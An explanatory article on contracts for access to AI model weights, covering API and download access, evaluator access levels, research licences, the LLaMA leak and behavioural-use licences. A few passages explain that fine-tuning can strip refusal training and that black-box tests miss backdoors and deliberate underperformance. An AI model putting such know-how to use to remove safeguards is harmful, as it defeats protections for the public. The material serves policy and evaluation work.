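# Contract terms for access to frontier AI model weights

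## Model weights, forms of access and the contracts that govern them

An access agreement for a frontier AI model is a contract between the company that controls the model (the provider) and an outside party that wants to use or study it (the recipient). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the kind that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build. Recipients include academic researchers, safety evaluators, business customers, cloud companies and government laboratories. Some get only the right to send the model questions, and a few get a full copy of its weights.

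Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A language model converts text into numbers, then performs a very long series of multiplications and additions to estimate how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that stay the same for every input, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the estimates are good.

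A drafter might want to borrow the definition of a model weight in SB 53, California's frontier AI statute. The text that Counsel Stack publishes defines it in part as a "numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". But the statute counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so a contract for a smaller model that copied the definition, threshold included, would cover none of that model's weights.

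### What a recipient can do with a copy

Anyone who has a model's weights, the code to run it and enough hardware has a working model. The code is easy to write, but the weights are expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yet the weights of a model with 120 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, make up a 240-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Once that file is on the recipient's machine, requests to the model don't pass through the provider's servers, so the provider cannot log them, block them or know that they were made.

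A recipient can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Much of a commercial model's tendency to decline dangerous requests comes from fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning can undo it. Other safeguards, such as filters that scan prompts on the provider's servers, are not included with the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove. However, the safety report cites evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, and OpenAI reported that maliciously tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models stayed below its high-capability thresholds. These results concern how dangerous an altered model can become, and do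 not give the provider control over the alterations.

A recipient can also pass the file on. If the provider has published it, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall copies already saved. A copy given to one named laboratory is easier to control, since the laboratory can delete it and the provider can ask for proof. That still depends on the laboratory's honesty, and a third party who got the file from the laboratory has not signed a contract with the provider.

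The contract matters more once a copy of the weights has left the provider. While the provider runs the model, the contract backs up controls that already work, such as filters, logs, usage limits and the power to close an account. After a copy has left, the provider relies mostly on the recipient's promise, which is much harder to check because the provider can no longer see what the recipient does.

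### From an API to a downloaded copy

Letting people use a model without giving them a copy is now called "structured access", a name that comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Shevlane proposed that developers allow "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of handing them out. The developer must restrict what people use the system for and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier if users never have a copy of the model. In GovAI's plain-language introduction, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane also argued against withholding models entirely, because outside researchers who cannot study a model cannot gain the understanding needed to make sure that it is safe.

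*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still credits Shevlane with this account, and summarizes the appeal for developers as the ability to enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access. It fairly objects that developers make all of these decisions about their own interfaces, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers.

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six steps from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different order, based on how much control the provider keeps, is more useful for drafting contracts.

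The API is the form of access closest to the provider. The recipient's software sends text to the model and gets text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This is black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

Through the same channel, a provider can also let the recipient see how probable the model rated each candidate for the next fragment of text (log-probabilities), or fine-tune the model on the recipient's own data while keeping the tuned weights on the provider's servers. This is called grey-box access because it exposes some of the model's internals. It can reveal more than the provider intended. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a recipient may be able to work out details of a model's architecture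 from the log-probabilities alone.

The next form of access is supervised on-site work, in which the recipient's staff use the provider's machines in the provider's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evaluator did this at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026.

With a hosted copy, the weights run on a computer outside the provider's own data centres, often because the recipient has data that it cannot send out. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that two other national laboratories share. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running there, on a classified network. Google sells something similar to businesses. Google Cloud's *Gemini on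 Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models on Google-managed hardware connected to the customer's local network, with confidential computing to protect the weights. Roughly, the processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory while it works on them, and a remote check confirms that the machine is running the expected software. Google Cloud also offers the underlying system air-gapped, with no outside connection. That suits a customer with secrets, but the provider can no longer monitor the system live or shut it off remotely, so it has to rely more on the contract.

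(A warning about words: Solaiman's list has a step called "hosted access", and so does a similar table in the safety report. In the safety report it means using a model through an app such as Midjourney, with the weights still at the provider. A contract that uses the phrase should define it.)

The most extensive form of access is a downloaded copy of the weights. The provider may post the file for anyone, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model. It may attach restrictions on use, as the BigScience research collaboration did with BLOOM. Or it may give the file only to applicants it approves, which is called gated release.

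Providers seldom give outsiders the full weights of their strongest closed models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access, meaning a full view of the internals, on a closed model. Even providers that grant extensive access usually stop well short of that. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. This access was remarkable by past standards but still black-box. Many agreements in this field therefore govern something less than access to weights, so a weights licence is often the wrong document for a drafter to start from.

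### Three levels of access for evaluators

Recipients can learn more about a model when they have deeper access to it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Each level sets how deep the access goes, how much background information the testers get and how long they have. In what follows, activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while handling a prompt, and gradients measure how the result would change if each weight changed slightly.

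| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What the recipient can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to the model, to versions saved during training and to versions without refusal training; its written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt (the standing instructions), topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform; at least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and a basic picture of dangerous abilities |
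| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the recipient's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus deployment settings and a detailed account of the provider's own test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, latent behaviour that plain queries miss, weak points in the safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct testing of the filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour and possible deliberate underperformance; whether the provider's reported results hold up |

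The argument for deeper access is that questions and answers cover only a small part of what a model might do. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. More time or documentation does not make up for this. Even with the complete training data, an evaluator limited to black-box access would find a backdoor very hard to detect. Providers worry about leaks, however, since activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model. The paper responds that AL2 is feasible today with existing safeguards, while AL3 is more experimental.

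These levels are a non-binding proposal. The paper matches them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the Code does not specify what is appropriate in practice, and the paper says that people may read it differently. Companies have given evaluators less time than even AL1 calls for. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. It is safer for a drafter to list the items of access than to write only "AL2 access", because the paper's general description of grey-box access includes a view of some activations, while its list for AL2 leaves them out.

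The levels measure what the recipient can see, which is separate from where the weights are stored. A provider can grant white-box access through an API or on its own premises without the weights file leaving. But a customer with a sealed Gemini machine on site has the weights and may see no more of them than any API user. A good contract covers visibility and custody in separate clauses, because different things can go wrong with each.

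### The basic instruments

Providers mostly use a few familiar kinds of document. A licence gives conditional permission to do something the provider could otherwise object to, such as copying or modifying the weights, and is the natural choice for downloads. Whether the law lets anyone own weights, and so license them as property, is an open question. Terms of service are the standard conditions for an online service. Everyone who opens an account accepts the same text, the provider can usually revise it, and the ordinary penalty for breaking the terms is losing the account.

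A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep information secret. By itself it gives the recipient no right to do anything with a model, so evaluators usually need another agreement too, such as an engagement letter that sets the scope and rules of the test.

The data use agreement comes from medical and social research. A hospital or biobank gives a researcher records about people for a stated project, and the researcher's institution typically promises to restrict who sees them, keep them secure, not pass them on, and destroy or return them at the end. Of the four, it is probably the closest fit for lending out weights, because the institution that supplies the records, like an AI provider, cannot watch what happens to a file that someone else holds.

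One deal can involve several of these contracts. An evaluator might sign an NDA and an engagement letter and also click through the API terms. Those terms may well forbid the attempts to bypass safeguards that the evaluator is there to make, so a clause stating which document prevails is worth having.

### What a drafter has to decide

Whatever the form of access, the same choices come up.

1. Who may have access? The recipient might be one named researcher, a team or a whole university, and the contract should settle whether students, contractors and affiliated companies count. Vetting people costs time, so a long list of users is expensive for both sides.

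2. Access to what? This means the exact version of the model, the depth of access, whether the filters are on, and for how long. Nobody can foresee every need, and Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on embedded assessments, recommend an agreed procedure for requesting more. Hardware belongs here too. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates making a model available from giving people access they can use, which takes resources as well as permission. A right to download a very large model does little for a laboratory that cannot run it.

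3. For which uses? The drafter can list what the recipient may do and forbid the rest, or list what it may not do and allow the rest. For a research project the first is tighter. Either way, the contract needs to cover what the recipient makes with the model. A fine-tuned copy is a new file with different numbers in it, and a clause about "the weights" may not obviously reach it.

4. With what security? Supervised work calls for company-managed devices, logging, minimal permissions and a ban on offsite copies. A downloaded or hosted copy calls for much more, because it gives thieves a second place to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres themselves may not withstand the most capable attackers, and a university department is unlikely to do better.

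5. What may the recipient publish? The answers run from nothing at all, through a bare statement that the work took place, to a detailed report. The provider will want time to correct errors and remove sensitive details. If it can also remove findings because they are unflattering, readers have little reason to trust what remains.

6. What follows a breach? With API access the provider can cut the recipient off the same afternoon. With a copy it can demand deletion, proof of deletion and money, and none of these brings back a file that has already gone elsewhere. The recipient will often be the first to know about a leak and may be the only one, so a duty to report it within a fixed number of hours is probably worth more to the provider than another paragraph of penalties.

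## Research licences for downloading weights

In a gated research release, an applicant fills in a form, accepts terms that limit the work to non-commercial research, and receives a copy of the weights. Meta released language models this way in 2022 and early 2023. Google DeepMind now releases AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, the same way. AlphaFold 3 is not a general-purpose frontier model, and its weights take up only about one gigabyte, but giving strangers a copy of the weights raises much the same contractual problems for any model.

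### From four partners to hundreds

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its new language model, GPT-2, to mass-produce disinformation. By August it had published versions with up to 774 million parameters but was holding back the full model, which had about 1.5 billion. It shared the full model with four research organisations. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI planned to use the findings to decide whether to release the full model. It also published its non-commercial sharing agreement for others to copy.

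The agreements did more to preserve a head start than to keep the model secret, since OpenAI had already talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, OpenAI released the full model to everyone.

A provider cannot negotiate individually with hundreds of partners. Meta used a standard licence, the *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), for OPT-175B, a language model it released in May 2022. Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access through a request form, according to AI Business' *Meta AI releases vast language model to expand access to innovation*, and they accepted the licence by clicking "I Accept". Hundreds of universities, laboratories and other bodies had access, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B*. When Meta released LLaMA, a later language model, in February 2023, it reused the licence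 almost word for word. The main addition in Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* is a longer clause on export controls, which also bans using a proxy to disguise one's location.

### Getting a copy of AlphaFold 3

Applicants for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* must provide their name, country, work email address, Google account and non-commercial organisation, with a web page to show that the organisation exists. The only other question on the form, according to instructions from Boston University, is whether the applicant will give colleagues access, so applicants aren't asked what they want to study. The vetting therefore confirms little more than that the organisation exists and that the applicant has an email address there.

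Google decides on applications at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days. A successful applicant gets an email with a download link. Each file contains an identifier unique to that request, and Google keeps time-stamped records of access and downloads to investigate violations. Deleting the Google account does not delete those records.

The code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* is distributed separately from the weights. Google's request form lists the code under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, but the repository puts it under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A company relying on the Apache licence would still have no right to the weights.

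### What the recipient agrees to

Meta limited OPT-175B and LLaMA to non-commercial research and also banned some fields, including military work, surveillance and biometric processing. An industry laboratory could qualify if its research was non-commercial. Google DeepMind is stricter and requires both the organisation and the use to be non-commercial. This excludes some harmless corporate research, but it is much easier to check where someone works than how they use a file. Neither company ties the licence to a named project, so a recipient can reuse weights obtained for one study in another.

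The licences differ more on whether recipients may pass on copies. For AlphaFold 3, Google forbids sharing the parameters outside the recipient's organisation, and nobody may use a copy that did not come directly from Google. Meta's LLaMA licence was surprisingly loose for a gated release. It includes a right to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and anyone who distributes a copy must include the licence and a copyright notice. It does not require the next person to have applied to Meta. A researcher who sent the weights and the licence to a friend at another university could reasonably have argued that this was allowed. Meta could reply that the licence was personal and ruled out sublicensing, so the friend had no right to use the weights. Meta could have avoided this ambiguity by explicitly banning transfer to anyone it had not approved.

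Meta also made the licence and its own documentation the entire agreement, so it probably could not enforce an applicant's research plan on the request form as a promise. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a model of how DNA regulates genes, address this by requiring recipients to warrant that the information they gave Google to get access is correct and current.

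| Clause | Meta: OPT-175B and LLaMA | Google DeepMind: AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An individual, or someone who warrants authority to bind an employer | AlphaFold 3: a named applicant from a non-commercial body. AlphaGenome: the user, who confirms authority to bind the organisation |
| Purpose | Non-commercial research, with some fields banned | Non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations; AlphaGenome also excludes clinical use |
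| Sharing | Allowed for non-commercial research, with the licence attached | AlphaFold 3: only inside the organisation. AlphaGenome: allowed for non-commercial use, with the terms attached |
| Derivatives | Same limits as the original; no definition | AlphaGenome: same limits, and the definition covers distilled models |
| Outputs | No commercial use of data the model produces | Publication allowed with notice of the output terms. AlphaFold 3: no training of similar models. AlphaGenome: no training of any model unless the terms permit it |
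| Audit | No right to inspect | AlphaFold 3: marked files and download records. AlphaGenome: no right to inspect |
| Termination | Automatic on breach, or at any time on notice; no duty to delete | AlphaGenome: at any time, and the recipient must then delete all copies |
| Governing law | California; courts of San Mateo County | AlphaGenome: California; courts of Santa Clara County, with exceptions for some foreign users and public bodies |

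AlphaGenome's wording on derivatives is the better one to copy. It covers changes to the parameters and any new model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to perform similarly, so a recipient cannot escape the terms by distilling the model into a new one. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* for ESM3, a language model trained on proteins, goes further by extending "output derivatives" to sequences and molecules derived from the model's output. A laboratory that alters a protein the model suggested may therefore still be holding licensed material years later.

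These licence terms give the provider no control over scientific papers. Google asks AlphaFold 3 users to cite its paper in *Nature*, and Meta did not ask to see drafts. This is an advantage of a downloaded copy over a negotiated evaluation when the research might embarrass the provider.

Deletion clauses are hard to verify. InstaDeep can terminate its model licences on reasonable suspicion of a breach, and the recipient must then delete the models. AlphaGenome's terms impose a similar duty but do not require a certificate of deletion, which would at least mean that anyone falsely claiming deletion had to sign the claim. The terms also include an unusual and useful clause that lets either side bring a claim for at least two years after it knew, or should have known, of the facts, even if the ordinary legal deadline has passed. Google's reason is that breaches in research can take time to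 become apparent.

Other providers ask for less. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published the weights of its Command A language model in 2025 under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence with an acceptable-use policy. The Creative Commons licence lets people share copies and modified versions non-commercially, and it can't be revoked for anyone who follows its terms. Someone who breaks them loses permission, but regains it automatically by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it. This licence is sensible if the provider is content for the model to spread everywhere, but not if it may want to recall the model.

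### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and began sending the weights to approved researchers. On March 3 someone posted a link to a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. A torrent has no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads the files can also pass pieces of them to others. The same day somebody proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's own GitHub page, and said this would save Meta bandwidth.

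Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face as well. Meta sent takedown requests for some of them on March 6, and Hugging Face complied. On March 20 Meta sent GitHub a notice about a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from another site. Meta sent the notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains. GitHub removed the repository the next day.

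The notices made the files a little harder to find, but the torrent kept working. By then a programmer had also released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Some developers who built on LLaMA tried to respect the licence. Vicuna, a chatbot, was made by fine-tuning LLaMA, and its developers published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to get the original weights elsewhere, which in practice anyone could do. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so restricting access to the first model then protected little.

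Meta has never publicly named the leaker, and most of the contract was useless without a name. Automatic termination ended the permission of a person Meta could not identify. Meta had no one to hold to the indemnity, which requires a recipient to cover Meta's losses from a breach, and no one to sue in San Mateo County, where the licence requires disputes to be heard. Thousands of downloaders had never clicked "I Accept". The licence also treats use of the software as acceptance, but that is a weak basis for suing someone who got the files from a torrent and may never have seen the text. That left Meta with copyright, which does not require a contract with the person who has the copy. The websites complied, and no one tested whether copyright covers weights.

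Better drafting would have helped somewhat. The licence did not require recipients to keep the weights secure or report a leak, so a recipient whose account had been hacked could have stayed silent without breaching it. But the number of recipients was probably the larger problem. Suppose each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file. With OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4%. With 500 recipients, it is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A provider that would find a single leak intolerable should not give copies to hundreds of people, whatever the licence terms.

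The AlphaFold 3 terms require users to get the parameters directly from Google, so a copy passed on without Google's permission is clearly unlicensed. Even so, LocalFold, a tool that predicts protein structures in a web browser, offers a compressed version on Hugging Face for anyone to download, with a notice that downloading means accepting Google's terms. Google may have agreed to this. If it has not, people who download the file there have no right to use it, even if they follow the rest of the terms. The compression may well also have removed any identifier in the original file.

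### An individual's signature or an institution's

An individual can accept licence terms in a minute, while a university contracts office often takes weeks and may want changes. A provider that wants many researchers to try its model therefore has a strong reason to let them sign for themselves.

An individual's promise gives a provider little recourse after a serious breach. Meta's indemnity has no upper limit, and a doctoral student who owed Meta the value of a leaked model could not pay. A university has assets and insurance, can discipline the person responsible, and will still be there after the student graduates. It also controls the computers that hold the file, and that control is probably more useful to the provider than the university's money.

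Standard terms often try to bind both the researcher and their institution by having the researcher click to accept on the institution's behalf. Meta required anyone doing so to warrant "full legal authority", while users of Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome confirm that they have authority "either explicitly or implicitly". Most researchers have no power to sign contracts for their university. If the university did nothing to suggest otherwise, it may not be bound, leaving the provider with an agreement only from the researcher, who has also made a false statement about their authority. Many public bodies also cannot legally promise an indemnity. The AlphaGenome terms waive this requirement for them, but Meta's licence does not.

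University computing centres have had to decide for themselves how AlphaFold 3's terms apply to shared machines, and they disagree. Boston University tells each user to get a personal copy and to answer "No" when Google asks about sharing. The Ohio Supercomputer Center has stopped keeping a central copy because of the terms, according to its *AlphaFold 3* page. Oregon State University's *AlphaFold 3* procedure requires users to forward Google's approval email to staff before they get access. Michigan State University offers an institutional copy to users who acknowledge the terms. At the University of York, users accept the terms on a form and the university then adds them to an access group, according to its *AlphaFold 3* guide.

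Clemson University's *AlphaFold3* page describes the parameters as public under an "updated policy", and the university supplies them to every user of its cluster. But Google's repository still required individual approval in June 2026, so another university should ask Google before relying on Clemson's interpretation.

The choice between personal and shared copies also affects how precisely the provider can trace a leak. The identifier in a leaked personal copy points to one applicant, while the identifier in a shared institutional copy points to the whole university, which then has to work out from its own logs who took the file. A provider that accepts institutional copies should therefore require those logs, and a contract that mentions only "the recipient" does not do this.

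If a model's leak would cause only minor problems, it is enough for a verified researcher to click to accept the licence. For weights that the provider needs to keep contained, an authorised official should sign for the institution and each user should sign too, as clinical databases commonly require for patient records. To avoid a delay with every project, the institution can negotiate one master agreement covering security, leak reports, discipline and deletion, and then add researchers by name on a one-page form.

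## Responsible AI licences and other restrictions that travel with the weights

When a provider lets recipients pass a model on, most of the model's eventual users will never deal with the provider. Some providers try to restrict those users through the licence. Behavioural-use clauses forbid particular uses of the model, and a flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient.

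Suppose a university downloads and fine-tunes a model whose licence forbids harassment, then gives the result to a start-up, which builds a public chatbot. The university must pass the ban on to the start-up, which must pass it on to the chatbot's users. If the start-up deletes the licence file instead, the next recipient may never learn of the ban, and a court probably would not hold them to it.

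### From "Good, not Evil" to BLOOM

Restrictions on use are older than language models. The licence for JSON, a common format for exchanging data, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor, McDuff and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) that most people can persuade themselves that their own work isn't evil. Their paper, first circulated in 2020, proposed specific prohibitions that a developer could enforce in court.

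Some sample clauses for responsible AI licences turn an ethical code, the Montreal Declaration, into licence terms, such as a ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". Others are based on a model's documented weaknesses. One forbids using a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else. Clauses based on known weaknesses are easier to defend, because a developer knows more than its users about where the model fails but has no special expertise in what counts as propaganda.

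The paper ends with a sample licence. It requires anyone who distributes the software to include the full licence, and its bans cover the recipient and "any third party subject to Your control". After a violation, the licensor can disable the software with built-in instructions, demand written certification that all copies have been destroyed, and post a notice on its website for a year.

BigScience and the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) initiative then wrote a licence for BLOOM, BigScience's multilingual language model. Several variants followed. A ResearchRAIL permits only research, while an OpenRAIL permits any use, modification and distribution, including for commercial purposes, as long as the behavioural restrictions stay attached. "RAIL" alone can mean either a proprietary licence with such restrictions or the whole family, so a contract should identify the exact licence text and version.

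### BLOOM's licence

The BigScience (2022) licence for BLOOM grants everyone a free and "irrevocable" right to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the model. Attachment A lists the restrictions. Among other things, nobody may use BLOOM to break the law, harass people, give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime.

The flow-down clause obliges a recipient to "require all of Your users" to follow the use restrictions, including people who use the model through a website without receiving a copy. Someone who fine-tunes BLOOM may sell the new version under a different licence if that licence keeps the restrictions. BigScience also counts distilled models as derivatives, as Google DeepMind does for AlphaGenome, so the restrictions apply to distilled models too.

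BigScience claims no rights in the text that BLOOM produces, but "no use of the output" may contravene the licence. This condition is broad because one of the restrictions forbids generating or sharing text "in any context" without a clear statement that a machine wrote it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion that BigScience's yjernite opened, a researcher objected that this clause affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling such text as machine-written makes it less effective as a disguise.

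BigScience also reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates the licence. This right would matter only if the recipient's software accepted instructions from BigScience. Recipients must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", which is awkward for a scientist who needs the old version to repeat an experiment.

BigScience's licence has no clause ending a recipient's rights if they break the use restrictions, though BigScience could argue that it never permitted the forbidden uses. A later licence from BigCode, a research collaboration on code-writing models, removes this uncertainty by making compliance "a condition to the grants". Drafters should copy that wording, because breaking a condition may infringe copyright, while breaking a promise is only a breach of contract.

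### Llama 4's licence

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) also allows free use and redistribution with restrictions, but it protects Meta's commercial interests too. The licence incorporates by reference a separate Acceptable Use Policy, which lists the banned uses. Meta forbids presenting the model's output as human-generated but does not require a label on every sentence. This is much easier to comply with than BLOOM's rule.

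As under the first LLaMA licence, anyone distributing Meta's model must "provide a copy of this Agreement" and keep a copyright notice, and using the model counts as accepting the terms. Unlike BigScience, Meta does not require distributors to make their users comply, and people using a chatbot built on the model are unlikely to see the agreement or the use policy.

**Fine-tuned versions and models trained on outputs.** Llama recipients own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original, and must attach the agreement when they distribute them. Llama 2's 2023 licence banned recipients from using the model's outputs "to improve any other large language model". Llama 4's licence drops this ban but requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama".

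The duty to attach the agreement applies to Llama and its "derivative works", but the licence does not define that term, and a separate model trained on Llama's outputs may not count as one. Its developer could put "Llama" at the front of the name and still argue that Meta's use restrictions don't apply. BLOOM's licence prevents this by defining derivatives to include such models.

The Llama licence requires anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. This is the easiest duty in the licence to check, since anyone can look at a product page, while checking whether a company's customers are writing fake reviews is far harder.

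**Large companies.** A company needs Meta's permission if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". When the threshold first appeared in Llama 2's licence, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Only that month counts, so a company that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to that version. People who receive Llama inside a finished consumer product are exempt.

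Revenue thresholds can work differently. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, lets companies with less than $20 million in yearly revenue use its Music 3 model commercially for free, according to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*. Companies above that line need written authorisation, so a start-up can outgrow its licence. It should find out what the authorisation costs before building a product on the model. (Comfy, which sells such licences, publishes no price list.)

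Moonshot AI attached a milder condition to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Moonshot gets publicity from its largest users without having to negotiate with them.

**Excluded territories.** The use policy denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both models that Meta released as Llama 4 are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both. Yet the licence names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for Europeans, so a European who read only the licence would reasonably conclude that it covered them. The exclusion is also awkward for companies with staff in several countries, and Meta's FAQ addresses the case of an employee who lives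 in the EU but works for a company outside it.

Atlas Cloud, a company that sells hosted access to AI models, reports that the weights licence for another MiniMax model, H3, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. It says the exclusion also covers the model's outputs, but that MiniMax's own API is available worldwide. If so, a British company could use H3 through the API but could not run it on its own machines.

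**Termination and changes to the terms.** Meta can terminate the licence only for a breach, after which the recipient must "delete and cease use of" the model. The licence also ends automatically if the recipient sues Meta over intellectual property in Llama. No clause lets Meta rewrite the licence for existing recipients. However, Meta keeps the latest version of the use policy on a web page, and the licence does not specify whether later changes bind people who have already downloaded the model. A recipient should save a dated copy of the policy. A provider that wants its changes to apply to old downloads needs to write that into the licence, and should expect some businesses to refuse.

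The Llama licence also contains a drafting slip to avoid. Recipients must cover Meta's costs if their use of Llama leads a third party to sue, but the list of clauses that survive termination omits this one. A recipient whose licence had ended could argue that the duty had ended too.

### Which models have dropped the restrictions

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are short, standard open-source licences that allow any use and mainly require people to keep the legal notices. Several leading developers prefer them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, May 2025) lists Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families with open-source licences. DeepSeek attached behavioural-use clauses to V3 but later released R1 under the MIT licence. OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August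 2025.

Meta now uses both standard open-source and custom licences. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Two months later Meta published the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, under a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms". This licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone with the weights of both models therefore has quite different obligations to Meta for each.

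So developers are not moving steadily towards plain licences. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, began with behavioural restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then went back. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that open-weight licences are "increasingly customized", with limits on commercial use, volume, branding and the training of competing models. It advises companies to check the licensing history of any model they get from an intermediary. That is sensible, because a fine-tuned model with an Apache label may descend from one whose licence did not allow that label.

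### What the adoption figures show

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted the licences on Hugging Face's model repositories, the pages from which people download models. RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024, but ranked fourth by downloads.

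For their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million repositories, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. Of those, 12.1% (roughly 78,000) used behavioural-use licences and 61.5% used open-source ones. They describe adoption of behavioural-use licences as growing, which was true in absolute numbers. But the share had halved in about sixteen months, even though the new count used a broader category that included Llama's licences. The figures predate both of Meta's Muse releases.

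The same paper reports on an online tool that generates licences. Each licence includes 10 mandatory behavioural clauses, and users can add any of 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 users created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests, and about half of the users customised the clauses. Research-only licences were the most popular. This shows that some developers want such licences and will tailor them if it is easy, though they may not have released models under the licences they created.

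These numbers record the licences that uploaders chose, or had to choose, and do not measure compliance. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and uploads the result must keep the original restrictions, so one developer's choice of licence can account for thousands of repositories. More than a million repositories had no licence. Some of them may contain fine-tuned copies of restricted models whose uploaders breached the terms by dropping them, and the 12.1% does not include these copies.

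Even a perfectly labelled repository doesn't show what people do with the model after downloading it. McDuff and colleagues concede this and call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code inside a product, but they are much worse at detecting whether someone is using the product to harass people.

### The dispute with the open-source movement

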